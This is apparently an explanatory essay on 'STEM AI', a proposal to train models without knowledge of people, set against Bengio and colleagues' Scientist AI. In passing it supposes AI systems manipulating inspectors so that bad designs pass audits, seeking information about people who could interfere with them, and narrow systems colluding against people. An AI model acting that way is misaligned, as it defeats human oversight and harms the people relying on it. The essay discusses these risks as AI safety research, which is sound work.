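Hubinger asked whether a team with a lead over its rivals could train each of his proposed systems without losing that lead. For STEM AI, he thought this would depend on how hard science and mathematics are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. There had already been progress in theorem proving and protein folding by 2020, but he left open whether it would carry over to harder problems.

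He was more worried about whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for, which he called one of STEM AI's biggest sticking points. Still, he thought solving technical problems alone might be valuable enough. Advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could help cure major illnesses and could be worth more than anything other kinds of AI produce.

His most serious objection is that STEM AI could not help to make later AI systems safe, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. He says this of no other proposal on his list. STEM AI could therefore give the world powerful technology, including better tools for building AI, without making the next AI any safer. He suggests that it could work on whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but he isn't sure that this would help. (It is also an odd project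 for a system that isn't supposed to think about people.)

The restriction also has a loophole, since a model that considers only technical problems could still build another model that considers other things. For example, if you asked the first model for the best program to forecast a shop's sales, it might write one that studies the customers.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that it is hard to tell an AI that doesn't model people what to do. Someone who asks for a good mass transit system also wants seats, lifts and stations that feel safe at night, but may forget to say so. An AI that models people can fill in these gaps, but otherwise somebody has to write everything down. They also suspect that some mental skills we would like an AI to have are hard to separate from information about human preferences.

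### Textbooks have authors

Some critics argue that even a corpus of mathematics textbooks would contain a lot about the world, because the people who wrote them used examples from daily life and analogies to familiar things. The evidence from code and science models supports this, since a few stray sentences in a technical corpus can reveal a good deal. But this only shows that a restricted model would know something about people, and it could still know far less than a general model. Critics sometimes concede this and ask how much useful work such a model could do.

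The same objection applies to having people judge the model's work. The quality of research depends partly on whether experts find it relevant, clear and convincing. If developers train a model on the experts' verdicts, it learns what convinces experts, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant most want to keep out. Correcting each step of the model's reasoning reveals far more about how an expert thinks than marking a final answer right or wrong.

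Another objection is that it is too late, because the leading language models have already learned from much of the internet. This is a good argument against turning an existing model into a STEM AI, since O'Brien and colleagues found that a little further training undoes attempts to suppress knowledge. It doesn't rule out training a new model from random weights, as BigCode did with StarCoderBase.

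The harder problem is that training a model without knowledge of people would not by itself stop other companies from building general models. Hubinger hoped that the technology from a STEM AI might give its owners a decisive lead, which they could use to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. To provide that lead, the restricted model would have to be much better at science than general models, but *SciTrust 2.0* found that specialised science models are mostly worse.

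### Does English bring common sense with it?

Most users would want to give a science model instructions in English. A model can know English without knowing every subject that people discuss in it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, could write a fluent answer about dry lips despite having almost no medical knowledge.

Common sense is harder to separate from language than medicine is. To predict the last word of "Jessica blew out the", a model has to associate blowing out with candles. To predict how "Annie apologised because she was" continues, it helps to know that people apologise for being late. Models learn what words mean largely from which words occur together, and much of common sense is knowing which things go together. Deleting a subject from the training data can't remove common sense, because it is in ordinary sentences on every subject.

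How much common sense a model learns from English probably depends on which English text it is trained on. A model that learned English from pump manuals would know that valves leak and that pressure can burst a pipe, but it might never learn why people bake cakes. AlphaCode suggests that a model can learn to follow written problems from comments, names and a small set of examples. Nobody seems to have tested how much everyday knowledge it picked up.

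Users could avoid English by writing their requests in a formal language. Lean, for example, is a language for stating theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them. This line says that for any whole number, there is a larger prime number:

```lean
theorem bigger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The model would write a proof, and a program would accept or reject it by the rules of logic. The model would need no English, since you could replace every name, such as `bigger_prime`, with an arbitrary one, such as `t417`. Its training would also use no human judgments of the proof, so this answers both parts of the objection about authors.

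However, very few requests can be written as theorems, and "find a drug that lowers blood pressure without making people dizzy" is not one of them. Someone would have to translate it into questions about molecules, and doing this well would require knowledge of both chemistry and patients. A general model could do the translating, but then the system would include a model with knowledge of people, and that model would determine what the other one works on.

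### What each kind of data would keep out

Developers have several ways to restrict a corpus, and those that keep out the most tend to be the least useful.

| Training data | Keeps out | Lets in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics only | English, everyday life, stereotypes | the skill and habits of the people who wrote the proofs | works only on problems with an exact statement |
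| Code without comments or meaningful names | most everyday knowledge | programmers' habits, text inside messages | takes no English instructions and writes unreadable code |
| Filtered papers | chosen subjects | English, some common sense, what readers find convincing | weaker in subjects close to the missing ones |
| Synthetic text from a general model | real names, and topics the writer model avoids | English, and perhaps some leanings of the writer model | depends on a general model |

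Training data generated from rules instead of by people would keep out the most knowledge of people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the rules of Go fit on about a page of code, and that DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human by learning from games it generated from those rules. Karvonen's chess model, by contrast, learned to estimate players' skill because its games came from people. A mathematical model trained like AlphaGo would generate statements and try to prove them, though somebody would still have to choose which theorems are worth proving.

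The same approach might work for parts of physics and chemistry. Bengio and colleagues note that physical laws can be written down briefly, but working out what they imply for a group of molecules takes an enormous amount of computation. A simulation based on these laws can generate as much training data as a developer has the computing power to produce, and none of the data would mention people. But physics simulations can't answer many useful questions, such as which treatment patients will keep taking.

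The closest experiment to training on code without comments or names is Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's, but their Java corpus was too small to produce a useful coding model. Training on such code at the scale of PolyCoder would be fairly cheap.

Galactica, a rough example of a model trained on filtered papers, did well in sociology even though its developers had dropped sociology papers from one of its sources. A thorough filter would also have to remove medical papers, because they describe patients. This would lose some of the benefits Hubinger hoped for, since a model that has learned no medicine would struggle to cure illnesses.

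Synthetic data looks like the best compromise. A developer could ask a general model to write chemistry lessons in plain English that never mention a person, and check the results automatically. Such data can be good: Aryabumi and colleagues found that synthetic Python problems made a code-only model much better at programming. The problems also made the model better at reasoning in ordinary English, which a STEM AI developer might not want. A general model that writes clear lessons has learned what readers find clear, so a model trained on its lessons may learn some of that too.

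### What larger models would change

Most of the clean evidence comes from models released in 2022 and 2023, which were much smaller and weaker than today's best models. A larger model trained on the same data would probably learn more about people.

A model first learns patterns that come up constantly, such as closing brackets. Knowing that nurses phone patients who live alone helps it predict only a few comments in a large corpus, so a small model gains more by learning something else. A larger model has room for rarer patterns. This may partly explain why the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance on MMLU.

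Larger models also need more data, and developers may relax their restrictions to get it, as StarCoder 2's developers did when they included Wikipedia and scientific preprints in their largest model's training data. Anyone training a restricted model at the scale of today's frontier models would face the same pressure.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medicine set larger models back more than smaller ones. This seems to point the other way, but they compared each filtered model with unfiltered ones, which learn a great deal of medicine as they grow. The gap can therefore widen even if filtered models also slowly learn more medicine as they grow.

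A model's size matters less if its training data contain almost nothing about people. A model trained only on computer-generated Go games cannot learn what a birthday is, whatever its size. Scale is therefore a much bigger problem for the bottom two rows of the table than for computer-generated mathematics.

A model trained without knowledge of people might also gain some once people start using it. A request such as "keep it short, the committee won't read past page two" reveals something useful about the committee. If the model also had goals and access to outside information, it would have a reason to find out about the people who could interfere with it. Ignorance of people therefore offers more protection in a sealed system of moderate ability than in an extremely capable one that can look things up.

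### Knowing about people without having goals

Bengio and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025, called Scientist AI. They argue that an AI system needs three things to be dangerous in the ways they discuss: intelligence (which includes knowledge), the ability to act in the world, and goals. They think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. STEM AI removes part of the knowledge, while Scientist AI would keep the knowledge but have no goals and only estimate probabilities.

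They also discuss narrow systems that learn from a limited dataset. They think such systems might be safe to operate if their limits make the risk small enough, but that some risk would remain, partly because several narrow systems could work together against us.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a later version of the design, which has three stages:

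1. A program rewrites ordinary sources as records of who said what. The sentence "Red is the best color" becomes the fact that a certain person said so. Only things like measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs count as direct facts.
2. Developers train a predictor on these records to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. They never reward it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer.
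3. Before the system releases an answer, a surrounding program uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely harm would be than if the system said nothing. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The Scientist AI predictor differs from an ordinary pretrained model in what it has to predict. Karvonen's chess model played badly after 20 random moves because it continued the game as weak players would. Similarly, a language model that continues a liar's sentence produces another lie. The Scientist AI predictor should instead estimate the probability that the liar made a statement and, separately, the probability that the statement is true.

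The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also gives a formal bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They sort possible predictors into groups whose members are about equally accurate. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were instead a billion, the bound would be 100% and therefore useless. They don't measure either number, but they argue that R should be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

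The bound also leaves out a lot, including honest mistakes and misuse of the system. The program that rewrites the sources exists only as a list of requirements. It is also unclear whether anyone can train such a predictor at a useful scale, since the 2025 paper says that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on theories with short descriptions in particular fields.

Scientist AI and STEM AI rest on different beliefs about what happens when a model learns to predict agents. Hubinger thinks this makes the model more likely to become an agent itself. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can model human behaviour as a scientist would without being an agent. Kumar and Garrabrant are in between, expecting the added risk to be small. If Bengio and colleagues are right, the case for keeping models ignorant of people depends mainly on the risks of trickery and weaker audits.

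Training a model without knowledge of people would limit some kinds of misuse. Bengio and colleagues warn that somebody could use a Scientist AI to write tailored propaganda or model how voters behave, and a model that knew nothing about voters would be little help with either. But a model that checks other systems has to know what hurts people to predict whether an action will hurt them, and Bengio and colleagues want the checking system to be at least as capable as the one it checks. A developer could also combine the approaches by using a model without knowledge of people to do the chemistry and a Scientist AI to check its proposals. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI this way with narrow systems.

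### How much ignorance is enough?

Each argument for keeping a model ignorant of people concerns a different kind of knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want from how we judge whether we have it, such as by approving a design that looks good. Their argument about audits concerns knowledge of how we judge, and the argument about manipulation concerns knowledge of our mistakes and reactions. They also worry about knowledge of what we value. If a programming error flipped a plus to a minus in the system's objective, a system built to solve puzzles would get worse at puzzles, while one built to satisfy our values might do the opposite of what we want.

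The audit argument supports the view that a model that knows less about people is safer, even if it knows something. In an invented example, a system produces 100 designs, of which 20 are good, and all the good ones look good to the inspectors. If the system knows nothing about inspectors, perhaps 10% of the 80 bad designs look good by accident, so 28 designs pass and 71% of those are good. If the system has learned a little about what inspectors like, perhaps 30% of the bad designs look good, and 45% of the designs that pass are good. If it has learned a lot, perhaps 60% of the bad designs look good, and the figure falls to 29%. The inspection becomes less useful gradually, so there is no obvious point at which the system knows too much.

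Kumar and Garrabrant write that if modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. They want developers to choose early. A partial model of people could be bad because a system might learn what reviewers approve of without learning what users need.

It may also be easier to check that a model has no knowledge of people than to check that it has only a safe amount. Hubinger's plan relies on tools that inspect the model's internals. Such a tool might be able to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people. Distinguishing harmless thinking about people from manipulative thinking would be much harder, because both involve predicting how somebody will react. However, the check would work only if the model had no ordinary reason to think about people, which is unlikely if it was trained on English papers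 or commented code.

No one seems to have stated how much knowledge of people would be too much. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. They want a system's outputs to have little mutual information with the human judgement that checks them, but they give no limit and no way to measure it. The Situational Awareness Dataset, by Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. It would be useful for checking whether a STEM AI knows that it is an AI, but it doesn't measure what the model knows about its overseers. The threshold in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues limits the predicted harm from an answer, not how much the predictor knows about people.
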